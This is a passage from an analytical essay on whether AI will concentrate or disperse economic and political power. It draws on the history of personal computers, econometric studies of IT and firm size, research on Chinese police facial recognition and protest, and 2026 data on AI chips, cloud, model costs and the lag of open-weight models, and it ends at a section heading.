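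Personal computers and the internet removed this advantage, and between about 1990 and 2004 candidates introduced most of the new techniques. Howard Dean, a former governor with little national support, began 2003 at 3 percent in a poll of Democrats. He built his campaign around the internet, raised almost $14 million that year and was leading the field by December, though he lost the nomination.

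The committees then recovered some of their power, because good information about voters was still expensive even though computers had become cheap. After Dean became its chairman in 2005, the Democratic committee offered to clean and store the state parties' voter records, at a cost of about $6 million, in exchange for access to them. This is the kind of codification that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model describes, and local officials had reason to resist it. In 1982 Janda had tried to computerise the records of Chicago's Democratic organisation, but its 80 local committeemen kept their knowledge of voters to themselves, and the project failed.

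Janda's account relies partly on his own experience, and other causes were at work. Candidates for an American party's nomination already had to run their own campaigns, which gave them a reason and the freedom to experiment. He thinks that, overall, technology underscored a decentralisation of American parties that predated computers, which fits the Irvine finding. Still, the sequence suggests that when any technology gets cheaper, it is useful to ask what else people need to use it well and who owns that.

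### Which way AI is going

In *How AI's future will echo the rise of the PC*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution think tank, Ahn (2026) expects AI to move from data centres to personal devices, as computing did. Phones and laptops increasingly contain chips designed to run AI models, and small models are becoming more capable. A model on someone's own device can use private files without sending them anywhere. Ahn also expects a variety of models to make society more resilient. If every investment firm relied on the same model, a flaw in it could lead them all to make the same mistake at once.

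But Ahn accepts that the core models will still come from large data centres, with only the personal adjustments made on the device. This weakens the comparison, because the owner of an Apple II did not depend on IBM for improvements. If the developers of core models stopped publishing them, people with personal AI would keep what they had and gradually fall behind.

In *All Watched Over*, Barak draws the opposite conclusion from the same history. He argues that the Californian hobbyists succeeded because computers were getting smaller, while AI systems are getting bigger and moving into ever larger data centres. He adds that the United States is falling behind in open-weight models and that closed models face increasing restrictions.

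Karpathy, an AI researcher who was among the founders of OpenAI, made a third argument in April 2025. He thought language models had reversed the usual order, because ordinary people were benefiting more than companies and governments. He gave three reasons:

- The models had near-expert ability in a great many fields but were shallow and made mistakes. An organisation already employs experts, so it got slightly better at what it could do before. An individual is expert in one field at most, and could now write software or make sense of a contract.
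- Organisations have more complicated problems, with old computer systems, security rules and legal risks, and a mistake can be very costly.
- Large organisations change slowly, because of habit, internal rivalries and the need to retrain staff.

All three describe a period that may be short. After AI's recent results in mathematics, "shallow" no longer describes the best models, and organisations can retrain staff and replace old systems. Karpathy's evidence that individuals gained more was also weak, because it was mainly ChatGPT's 400 million weekly users, some of whom were presumably using it at work.

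The reversal was also less new than he thought. Hobbyists had personal computers before most companies saw any use for them, but by 1995, according to Campbell-Kelly, organisations were buying most personal computer software.

Karpathy's optimism depended on money being unable to buy a much better model. That was true in early 2025, when a billionaire used the same ChatGPT as everyone else. If it changed, Karpathy wrote, large organisations could buy more intelligence and rich families could buy better tutors than their neighbours. He expected larger training runs, longer computation on each question and the combined use of many model outputs to widen the gap between what the rich and everyone else could use. He expected distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a large one, to narrow it.

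The condition now holds only in part, because users can pay for extra compute when they run a model, and the owner of the most capable model can refuse to sell access to it. A free chatbot may still be better than anything available in 2025, but its user can no longer assume that a bank or a ministry is using the same system.

### Testing the analogy

The personal computer spread power because several conditions held at once. AI meets some of them, depending on whether the model is a small open-weight model or a frontier model.

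| Condition | Personal computers, about 1980 | Small open-weight models | Frontier models with private weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Small machines gave as much power per dollar as large ones | Cheap to run, expensive for someone to develop | Very expensive to develop |
| Who can run it | Any buyer | Anyone with a suitable device | The owner, who sells access |
| Who can alter it | Any competent hobbyist | Anyone with some skill and hardware | The owner, and customers within set limits |
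| Lock-in | Low until one operating system became standard | Low | Low for casual users, higher for businesses that build on one model |
| Government policy | Antitrust pressure on the dominant company | Hard to control after release | Easier to control, through a few companies and their chips |

Barak's comparison with mainframes gets the direction of costs right, but AI does not follow Grosch's law, under which twice the money bought four times the computing power. AI developers use scaling laws that relate a model's performance to the compute and data that go into it, and these show each doubling of compute reducing errors by less than the one before. On this measure, a giant model is worse value for money than a giant mainframe was.

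Large budgets still have an advantage because the abilities of separate models do not simply add up. Ten departments with small computers could run ten payrolls, but ten laboratories that each have a tenth of a leader's budget generally cannot combine their models to match the leader's. A developer also pays for training once, however many customers it has. Development costs of $500 million come to $500 per customer if there are a million customers, but $1 if there are 500 million.

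Running a model is easier to divide up than building one, so Ahn could be right about where people use AI while Barak is right about where companies develop it. Changing a model falls between the two. Someone with the weights can train a model further on local court records or a minority language, which costs much less than building one. But anyone who adapts an open model starts with what its developer chose to release, whereas VisiCalc's writers could make the best spreadsheet in the world because there was no other.

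Lock-in depends on how much customers have built around a model. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes can change supplier in a minute, but a company would need much longer if it has connected a model to its accounts, tested it on thousands of cases and trained staff to work with that particular model. Standard ways of connecting models would make switching easier. Campbell-Kelly observes that people cared passionately about their word processors but hardly at all about their operating systems, so they had no reason to switch operating systems. AI models could become similar if they run underneath the products people choose.

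Even strong platforms have lost their position. Bresnahan and Greenstein (1999), in *Technological Competition and the Structure of the Computer Industry*, found that challengers usually started by serving new kinds of customers rather than competing directly with a dominant platform, and later moved into the older market, as personal computers did. A small AI model that runs offline on farm machinery or in village clinics might do the same. It would have less time to grow unnoticed than early personal computers like the Altair had, because the leading AI companies also make small models and know this history.

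Government policy helped both to centralise computing and to disperse it. The American government paid for SAGE, an air-defence system that cost $8 billion and employed 700 programmers when the whole country had an estimated 1,200. The project was highly centralised, but it trained people for an entire industry. The Mercatus Center describes how Congress and the Justice Department later worked against IBM while it dominated mainframes. Governments that want AI to spread could likewise fund training and restrain dominant companies.

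Governments that want to restrict AI have a better chance than they had with encryption, at least at the frontier. Zimmermann needed only a home computer to write his encryption program, whereas a frontier developer needs large shipments of chips, which officials can count and stop at a border. In the 1990s, software companies and privacy campaigners both wanted restrictions on encryption abolished, but a company that sells access to a private AI model may welcome rules that make it harder for others to publish theirs.

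### Good enough and best available

Personal computers were always less powerful than the best computers of their day. By Campbell-Kelly's account, the machines of 1975 to 1978 were roughly as capable as a mainframe from the mid-1950s. By about 1982 they were approaching a mainframe from the mid-1970s. They still changed people's lives, because writing letters and keeping accounts take only a certain amount of computing power, and having more hardly helps.

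In AI, the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability can fall while the cost of building the most capable model rises. Suppose a leading model costs $300 million to develop. Each year, the cost of matching it falls by two-thirds, and the leaders double their spending on a new model. After two years, a newcomer can match the original for about $33 million, but the newest model costs $1.2 billion. Power over AI can therefore appear to be dispersing or concentrating, depending on which of these costs is measured.

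Which figure matters more depends on the task. A patient who wants a blood test explained needs only a model that is good enough, even if a hospital has a better one. By that standard, AI may spread faster than computing did, since open-weight models trail the frontier by months instead of decades. In a lawsuit, a financial market or a cyberattack, the result depends on what the other side has, so even a lag of months can be a serious disadvantage.

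By 2012, both American presidential candidates had all the computers they could use. But according to an account that Janda cites, Barack Obama's campaign had better information about voters than Mitt Romney's, which started its database later, with less money, and never caught up. Romney's systems also failed on election day.

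## Statistical studies of company size and of state power

Obama and Romney differed in much besides their databases, so we can't tell from one election how much the databases mattered. Economists try to get around this problem by comparing thousands of companies or hundreds of cities. They also look for an instrument, which is something that gives some companies or cities more computing than others but cannot affect the outcome in any other way. A good instrument serves the same purpose as random assignment in a medical trial. Good instruments are rare, and much of the argument over the studies below is about whether the researchers found one.

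### Smaller firms, then larger ones

American industries that invested more in computers between 1976 and 1989 ended up with smaller firms. Brynjolfsson, Malone and colleagues (1994), in *Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?*, compared each industry's computer capital with four measures of firm size, including employees and sales per firm. Average size fell most two to three years after the investment. One likely reason is that a company that can easily compare suppliers and track orders has less need to make everything itself. Im and colleagues (2013), in *Do Large Firms Become Smaller by Using Information Technology?*, found a similar pattern in nine years of data on individual companies. Their model also allowed for the possibility that a company's size determines how much it spends on computers.

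A market can become more concentrated even as the average firm gets smaller. Suppose ten firms each sell $10 million a year, so any four have 40 percent of the market. Then four of them double their sales, and a hundred new firms enter, each selling $100,000 a year. Average sales fall from $10 million to about $1.4 million, but the top four firms' share rises to 53 percent.

By the 2000s the relationship had reversed. Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang (2023), in *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration*, used confidential census records on about 5,000 American firms from 2004 to 2013. The firms were mostly large, averaging more than 3,800 employees and over $1 billion in sales. The table shows what three methods imply for a firm that doubles its spending on information technology (IT) per worker.

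| What the method compares | Employees | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| The same firm in different years | About 4% more the next year | About 7% more |
| Changes over periods of one to five years | A small gain at first, none from three years on | A gain that weakens towards five years |
| Industries with many and few desk workers (the instrument) | No clear effect | About 57% more |

The instrument is based on the idea that industries full of desk workers adopt computers earlier and use them more. But it is hard to believe that computers alone raised sales by 57 percent, and industries such as finance may have grown for other reasons. The first method gives a more plausible figure, although firms that expect to grow may buy more computers in advance. Sales rose more than employment under all three methods. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this "scale without mass", and they found that payroll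 fell as a share of sales.

They think large firms gain because software lets them copy a way of working. In 2002 the American pharmacy chain CVS found that a fault in how it filled prescriptions was driving customers away. It built a solution into its software and installed it in 4,000 pharmacies. A single pharmacy would have paid about as much to write the program but used it in only one shop. In the census data, firms that spent more on IT opened more establishments and entered more places and industries. The gain in sales increased with firm size and was clearly above zero only for larger firms.

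Across 815 industries, those whose IT spending grew faster also became more concentrated. A doubling of IT spending was associated with a rise of only about 6 percent in the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, for example from 1,000 to about 1,060.

### Software that rivals cannot buy

Many of these companies had software that nobody else could buy. *Industry Concentration and Information Technology* (Bessen 2020) measured investment in such proprietary systems by the share of software developers in an industry's workforce, leaving out industries that sell software. Industries with a larger share of developers were more concentrated, and the top four firms benefited most. Using several instrumental variables, Bessen concluded that proprietary software explained most of the rise in American industry concentration since 1980.

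However, Bessen attributes only a modest increase in the four-firm concentration ratio, 3 to 5 percent, to proprietary software. The increase also had little to do with Big Tech, which people usually blame. *Unlocking Frontier Technology* (Bessen, 2021) reports that firms spent $234 billion in 2019 on custom software and software for their own use, nearly as much as on industrial equipment other than IT. Only about 4 percent of software developers worked in Big Tech's industries.

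Some researchers deny that there was a general rise in concentration. Atkinson and Lage de Sousa (2021), in *No, Monopoly Has Not Grown*, a report for ITIF, found that the share of American industries with low concentration grew by about a quarter between 2002 and 2017. Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang found rising concentration in most sectors between 1976 and 2016, but they started earlier and gave more weight to industries with more employees. A simple count of industries gives a small trade as much weight as supermarkets. This matters for retail, where the average share of the top four firms in each industry rose from 30 percent in the 1990s to above 40 percent in the 2010s, according to ProMarket, a competition-policy publication of the University of Chicago. Both findings can be true, but the weighted one better reflects concentration in the industries where people work.

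### Why the sign changed

Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to changes in what software did. Computers can make it cheaper to deal with outside suppliers, which favours small firms, or to run a company's own branches, which favours large ones. In their account, the first effect was stronger in the 1980s, but the second grew as company-wide systems for stock, accounts and staff spread and, later, as cloud computing let every branch consult the same records.

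The benefits of size may also have taken years to appear. A company has to retrain staff and redesign its work before it gains from new software, and large firms can better afford this. Bessen's results suggest a further reason, that a firm can get a lasting lead from software it builds for itself but not from programs anyone can buy.

The reversal may partly be due to differences in the data, since the 1994 study compared industries, while the 2023 study mostly compared firms in a sample that leaned towards large ones. The effect may also never have gone in the same direction across the whole economy. A US Department of Commerce analysis of 46 industries used the share of employees in administrative support units as a rough measure of the upper levels of the hierarchy. IT was associated with a larger share in some industries and a smaller share in others, with no overall trend.

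The reversal shows the risk of forecasting AI by extending a trend from its first few years. When the 1994 study came out, it was good evidence that computers favoured small business.

### Who decides inside the company

A company can grow and still leave decisions to its local managers. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) begins with two jobs that technology changed in opposite ways. Ambassadors once decided matters of war and peace because they could not consult their governments in time, but now they mostly follow instructions. Nurses can now diagnose many complaints that used to need a doctor.

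Their explanation is that a junior person can either learn to handle a problem or ask someone senior, so cheaper information moves decisions down and cheaper communication moves them up. Suppose a plant manager could learn to make a certain kind of decision for $1,000 a year. The decision comes up 20 times a year, and asking headquarters costs $60 each time, or $1,200 a year, so learning is cheaper. If better communication cuts the cost of asking to $30, the yearly total falls to $600 and headquarters should decide. If better information then cuts the cost of learning to $500, the decision should go back to the plant.

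To test this, Bloom and colleagues used a 2006 telephone survey of plant managers at about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. Interviewers asked how much the managers could invest without approval, and who decided on hiring, new products and marketing. The researchers matched the answers with records of each firm's software.

Plant managers had more autonomy in firms that used enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which brings data on orders, stock, finance and staff into one system. They had less in firms with an intranet, a private network linking their sites. Each difference was about 0.19 standard deviations, which is small compared with how much plants typically vary. Factory workers with computer-aided design and manufacturing tools had more say over their pace and tasks, and their managers supervised more people.

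The opposite signs of the two results are persuasive because ERP and intranets tended to appear in the same firms, so a simple common cause, such as good management, would probably have pushed both results in the same direction. Bloom and colleagues also used firms' distance from Walldorf, the German town where the leading ERP company, SAP, has its headquarters, to estimate ERP's effect. Firms twice as far away were about 24 percent less likely to have ERP, and the analysis again suggested that ERP increased local autonomy. But Walldorf is in one of Europe's richest industrial regions, so distance from it may affect management in other ways.

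The ERP result counts against Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's forecast that AI will centralise decisions by making local knowledge codifiable. ERP turns much of what plant staff know into records that headquarters can read, yet managers of plants with ERP had more freedom. In 2006 headquarters still needed people to read those records, and their limited attention may have preserved the managers' freedom. AI removes much of that limit. It also makes information easier for the plant to get, and it can take some decisions without the manager or headquarters. A model in which managers either learn the answer or ask headquarters leaves out that last possibility.

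### What is known about AI and company size

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to produce larger firms and more concentrated industries, but they acknowledge that existing studies of IT and concentration do not yet account for transformative AI. The closest statistical evidence is about an earlier kind of AI. Tania Babina and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (2024), measured American companies' investment in AI during the 2010s by looking for AI skills in employees' CVs. Companies that invested more grew faster in sales and employment, mainly by developing new products. The growth came mostly in larger firms, and industries with more AI investment became more concentrated.

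In the 2010s, a company usually needed scarce specialists and a lot of data to use AI. A small firm can now rent a model that writes software, including the kind of custom software that Bessen thinks gave large firms their lead. If custom programs become cheap for everyone, that lead could shrink. But a retail chain can connect the same rented model to records of millions of sales and spread the cost over thousands of shops. The older results are therefore a better guide to AI that depends on a company's own data than to AI that any shopkeeper can use right away.

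To tell whether AI is dispersing control among companies, researchers would need to follow new firms' share of sales for several years and check whether those firms dealt with customers directly or depended on a platform to reach them. Counting new firms would not be enough, because a wave of one-person firms would lower average company size, as in the example of the hundred tiny entrants, without taking much business from the leaders.

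### Facial recognition and unrest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), the best-known statistical study of AI and state power, concerns Chinese police forces. It examines whether facial recognition helps an authoritarian government keep control, and whether the government's demand for the technology helps the companies that make it.

The study combined three sets of records. The first, drawn from news reports, covered 9,267 episodes of unrest (protests, public demands and threats such as boycotts) between 2014 and 2020. The second was a finance ministry database of almost 3 million government contracts, including about 28,000 that the study identified as public-security purchases from facial-recognition firms. The third listed the software those firms had registered. In one 2018 contract, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover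 at least 30 million people.

When unrest in a prefecture (a city and its surrounding area) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, which suggests that the police were reacting to it.

Something else might have caused both, such as rapid local growth, so the researchers used weather as an instrument for unrest. Weather predicted unrest well only when combined with unrest elsewhere in China. For example, thunder in one city on a day of protests in other cities helped predict whether that city would join in. This method gave an estimated effect of about 0.38. That figure depends partly on how the computer randomly divides the data, and the median over 100 divisions was 0.24, close to the simple estimate. Storms could also affect police budgets by damaging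 the local economy, but allowing for local income and tax revenue barely changed the result.

### Did the cameras reduce protest?

Police buy AI where they expect trouble, so comparing protest in places with more and less AI would be misleading. Beraja and colleagues instead compared how strongly places reacted to the same change in conditions. When conditions became one standard deviation more favourable to unrest, unrest rose by about 0.92 standard deviations in a prefecture with an average stock of police AI. Where the stock was one standard deviation above average, unrest rose by about 0.69, which means the extra AI removed a quarter of the effect.

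Where police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the reduction was more than half. Cameras without facial recognition made no clear difference. AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools made no clear difference either, which is evidence against the idea that well-run or technologically advanced places were simply calmer.

This is good evidence that the police systems had an effect, though the estimate of one quarter is imprecise. Nobody controlled the weather, but police forces chose how much AI to buy, and a force that bought facial recognition may also have recruited informers or put pressure on organisers' families, which contract records would not show. The researchers ruled out some other explanations, such as past unrest and police hiring. A fall in reported unrest also does not show whether people were afraid, in detention or less unhappy.

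Police departments that bought AI hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. This is a small, measured example of what the political theorists predict, that a state with AI will need fewer people to control the rest. The state still needed officers to make arrests, and those officers could still refuse an order.

### What the suppliers gained

The same contracts helped the companies. Beraja and colleagues followed firms before and after their first public-security contract in a place where recent unrest had been above average. Within two years, such a firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 percent. About five of these were commercial products, such as a recognition system for shops. The firms had not been growing unusually fast beforehand. They also became about three times as likely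 to start exporting, and their rivals without contracts did not appear to suffer.

Police contracts bring money and connections as well as data, so Beraja and colleagues compared them with contracts from other government agencies in places with similar levels of unrest. The police contracts led to about ten more products than the others. Adjusting for company size and contract value cut the difference to four. That difference was not statistically significant in the main comparison, but it was in the version that used the weather. Beraja and colleagues object that adjusting for contract value removes too much, because a large contract is one way procurement helps a firm. The evidence that police contracts help firms is therefore stronger than the evidence that they help more than other contracts of the same size.

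Counting products is also a poor measure of their importance. Beraja and colleagues describe the new software as mostly small inventions. They found a loop in which the government buys tools that help it keep control, and the purchases help companies make better ones. Company and government power grew together here, at the expense of people who might have protested. They do not claim that AI is the main source of China's political stability, or that repression is the main source of its AI industry.

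### Selling the systems abroad

Beraja, Kao and the same co-authors (2025) report in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* that China exports much more surveillance AI than other countries do, and that its lead is larger in surveillance AI than in other advanced technologies. Autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import surveillance AI, and more likely to buy it from China, especially after unrest at home. An earlier version of the paper found no such pattern in AI imports from the United States or in imports of other advanced technologies from China.

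The imports coincided with a wider decline in the buyers' political institutions, but that does not show that the systems caused it. A president who has decided to crush the opposition may order cameras and dismiss judges in the same year, and would have dismissed the judges without the cameras. The trade records are better evidence of what buyers wanted than of the systems' effects. They also suggest that a government no longer needs its own AI industry to get these tools, although it then depends on a foreign company to maintain them.

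### Phones in the hands of protesters

Earlier digital technologies often had the opposite effect. Beraja and colleagues contrast their result with research finding that phones and social media helped protest movements and populist parties. Marco Manacorda and Andrea Tesei (2020) compared mobile coverage with protests across Africa from 1998 to 2012. Phones increased protest during economic downturns, when people had more grievances. They used lightning as an instrumental variable because it damages phone equipment and so slows the spread of coverage.

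Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova (2020) studied how the social network VK affected the Russian protests of 2011. VK spread early to the home towns of people who had studied in St Petersburg with its founder, Pavel Durov, and the researchers used this accident as an instrument for VK use. A 10 percent increase in VK users made a protest in a city 4.6 percent more likely and increased the number of protesters by 19 percent. VK seemed to help people organise more than it turned them against the government, since support for the government rose where more people used the network. This fits Singh's account of coups, in which people's uncertainty about one another can matter more than their opinions.

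Mobile internet also lowered people's approval of their governments, but only in countries where the government did not censor the internet. Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya (2021) found this by comparing the spread of 3G networks with surveys of more than 800,000 people in 116 countries. As coverage expanded in Europe, governing parties lost votes and populist opposition parties gained them. Lower approval is a weak measure of popular power, since people may lose faith in a government without gaining influence over it.

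The censorship result suggests that a government can remove the effect if it controls the network. Russia tried another method. In 2014 Durov left the country, saying he had refused to give the security service data on organisers of Ukrainian protests and that businessmen close to the Kremlin now controlled VK. A study of the 2011 protests could not have detected this change, because it measured the network's effect while its founder was still in charge.

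### Which of these results apply to current AI

Phones and facial recognition differ in who can use them. Almost anyone can own a phone, and each new owner makes the others' phones more useful for organising. Facial recognition is of little use to a protester without street cameras or a file of identity photographs. General-purpose AI models are more like phones, since citizens and police can both use them. But police can connect a model to cameras, phone records and tax files, as a retail chain can connect one to its sales records.

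The Chinese systems also only matched faces, and an officer decided what to do next. A language model can read millions of messages and pick out the people who seem to be planning something, which would once have taken a large staff. The measured effect of facial recognition may therefore understate what a government could do now. It could also overstate a government's power if protesters used AI to find safer ways to organise, which the people in the 2014 to 2020 data could hardly do.

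All these studies are limited by the age of their data. The census data on American firms ended ten years before the paper appeared, and the Chinese contract data ended in 2019, before companies sold chatbots to the public. With similar delays, a comparable study of the AI systems that police forces and companies bought in 2026 would appear between 2030 and 2036.

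## Measurements of the AI industry: chips, money, prices and open models

Company accounts and industry surveys appear much sooner than studies of that kind. Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, published its accounts for the three months to October 2026 in mid-November, and testers can score a new model within days of its release. These figures give a fairly current picture of who has power over AI. They are weaker evidence of who has control over society, because they measure sales, prices and test scores.

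### Chips

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, divide the AI industry into four levels: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. ChatGPT, for example, is an application. When they wrote, it relied on the model GPT-4, which ran in Microsoft's data centres on chips designed by Nvidia and made by the Taiwanese company TSMC. They found many companies selling applications but only a few at the lower levels. A company that dominates a lower level can favour its own products at the levels above.

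The reports they cite put Nvidia's share of the graphics processors used for AI at between 80 and 95 percent in 2023. Manufacturing is concentrated too. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC's share of the world's contract chip-making at 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, followed by Samsung with 5.9 percent, China's SMIC with 5.4 and Taiwan's UMC with 3.9. The four-firm concentration ratio is therefore 87.7 percent, above the 80 percent at which ITIF calls an industry highly concentrated. TSMC's share alone contributes more than 5,200 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. These figures include chips for phones and televisions, so they may understate TSMC's share of AI chip-making. TSMC needs lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, the only supplier of the kind needed for the smallest chips.

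Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier, and kept about 75 cents of every dollar after the direct cost of its products. Profits like these normally attract competitors, but even a newcomer with a better design would need manufacturing capacity and supplies that Nvidia has not already reserved. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months, and the latest increase was mainly for memory chips.

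The most serious challenge to Nvidia comes from its own customers. The largest cloud companies bought 56 percent of the data-centre products it sold in the quarter, and Google has begun selling chips it designed to other data-centre operators. Nvidia could therefore lose much of its market without anyone smaller gaining power over AI.

### Cloud computing

Synergy Research Group estimates that Amazon had 26 percent of the cloud market in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19 and Google 16, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) adds Oracle and Alibaba, with 4 percent each. The four-firm ratio is about 65 percent, so the cloud market is not highly concentrated by ITIF's standard. The three leaders' combined share fell to 61 percent from the 63 percent reported a year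 earlier in Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025).

But AI accounts for only about a third of those sales, and the figures leave out machines that companies keep for their own use. Epoch AI, a research organisation, counts chips instead, and estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The estimate misses some chips and stops before the leaders' share of cloud sales fell. Still, ownership is a better measure of power over AI than cloud sales, because an owner can stop renting out its chips and use them itself.

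New companies can enter this market if they have enough money. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) notes that SpaceX and Anthropic had just joined the ten largest providers for the first time. Both are large companies, and Epoch AI puts the industry's capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year.

### Models, and what they cost

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025. OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s (an Nvidia chip from 2022), Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's laboratory 1 million and SpaceX's AI division 0.6 million. The margins of error are wide enough that Google DeepMind may have been using more compute than OpenAI.

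OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of this compute. Anthropic's main suppliers have been Amazon and Google, and Google sells a competing model. Google could raise Anthropic's rent or give its own researchers the best machines, though it would risk losing a very large customer.

OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. It has about a billion users, so this is about $50 per user. In 2025, about half of its compute went to research and training. If the split is similar in 2026, these fixed costs will come to about $25 per user. A rival with ten million users would have to spend about $2,500 per user to match OpenAI's spending on research and training.

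The AI Now Institute (2025), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, argued that the leading AI developers had hardly changed in two years because the same few firms controlled the compute. All five companies on Epoch's list are among those the institute named, which supports its argument. The institute also wrote that AI had no profitable uses, nor any on the horizon, but Anthropic's accounts have since made that claim hard to maintain.

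Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, twelve times as much as a year before, according to Fortune's report on the company's securities filing of 2 November 2026. Quarterly growth had slowed from about 144 percent to about 47 percent. Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter but an operating loss of $567 million in the third, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for compute. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares.

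The filing also disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, equal to 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Later in November Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time and raised $81.3 billion, which *Fourteen to One* (Herbst 2026) describes as the largest such sale on record. The proceeds would cover about 9 percent of the commitments. Anthropic therefore has to keep growing fast or keep raising money, which gives investors and suppliers leverage over it.

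Selling shares to the public did little to spread ownership. The Associated Press reported a base offering of 980 million shares and a company worth roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading, which implies that the new shareholders held about 5 percent. Herbst cites a calculation that Anthropic's founders and employees, about 5,300 people, held $433 billion that day. The poorest third of American households, about 45 million families, held $432 billion in total. The share price fell 8.5 percent the next day, so the near-exact match means little, but the two totals remained similar in size.

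### Applications

ChatGPT and Google's Gemini each have about a billion users. IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026) reports that Gemini has just reached that number. Many people use both, so user counts do not show market shares. A small team can build an application on a rented model within days. Finding customers is harder, and the company that rents out the model often has a competing application.

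Business use is very uneven. More than 2,600 of Google's cloud customers each processed at least 100 billion tokens (the fragments of words that models process) through its Gemini Enterprise service in a year. About 75 of them processed at least 10 trillion, a hundred times that minimum.

### Which governments have a hold

| Level | Where the leading companies are | What a government can do | What limits it |
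|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | United States | License exports | Buyers can turn to other designers, such as China's Huawei |
| Chip-making and its machines | Taiwan, Netherlands | Restrict what the factories and machine-makers sell | The companies depend on foreign customers and suppliers |
| Cloud | United States, with data centres in many countries | Give orders to companies based there; refuse land or electricity for data centres | Host countries seldom own the chips |
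| Models | United States for private models, China for open-weight ones | Restrict training, sale or publication | Nobody can recall downloaded weights |
| Applications | Many countries | Ban or regulate an application at home | Users can find substitutes |

The United States has the strongest position, but it depends on factories in Taiwan and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands. China has companies at every level, including SMIC, Huawei and Alibaba, though SMIC's share of chipmaking is less than a tenth of TSMC's. A country without such companies can still regulate AI applications, but it has little influence over which models exist.

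### Matching last year's model

Matching an older model takes much less compute than building the best new one. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into a single score. Nearly six months later, the Chinese company Moonshot published Kimi K2.5, which scores 148. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about one-eleventh as much compute to train it as OpenAI had used for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5's training compute was also only about a seventeenth of the 10²⁶ operations required to meet California's definition of a frontier model.

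Epoch calls its GPT-5 figure speculative, and neither figure includes the cost of failed experiments. Later developers can also learn from what the leaders publish and from the answers the leaders' models give, so the leaders pay for some of the research that makes catching up cheaper.

Users' costs can fall just as sharply. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at one-thirtieth of the cost. One comparison cannot establish a yearly rate, and some of the difference may have been OpenAI's profit margin.

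The price of the newest models may not fall at all. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. When compute is scarce, its owners can sell it to whoever pays most.

### How far open-weight models lag

To measure the lag, Epoch took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It then found the most recent date on which the leading model of the time was not clearly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. Epoch counted a statistical tie as catching up, and when it required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months. The average difference in scores was 8 points, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 11.

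In September 2026 Epoch reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a four-month lag equals about 4.7 points and a six-month lag about 7, so the stricter test's estimate of six months is closer to the measured gap of 8 points.

| Comparison with the best released model | Lag | Equivalent at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, counting ties | 4 months | 4.7 points |
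| Best open-weight model, strictly higher score | 6 months | 7 points |
| Open-weight models on private tests | 8–10 months | 9–12 points |
| Models that run on a consumer graphics card | Up to 12 months | Up to 14 points |

The third row comes from *How far behind are open models?*, which compared results on 17 tests. On tests whose questions are public, the lag was only four to six months. Developers of open-weight models may train harder for the public tests. If so, Epoch's average is too favourable to those models. This row's conversion to points is rough because the 17 tests are a different measure from Epoch's index.

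It is unclear whether the gap is closing. The same comparison found the gap smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1. Epoch AI put the lag at three months in October 2025 and at six to seven months in October 2026. For hacking skills, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that a British government institute measured a lag of four to seven months.

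A lag measured in months can also hide a sudden jump at the frontier. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4 after only 3.4 months. By then, both were well behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which scored 60 on the index used there, compared with 51 for GLM-5.2.

### Who publishes the weights

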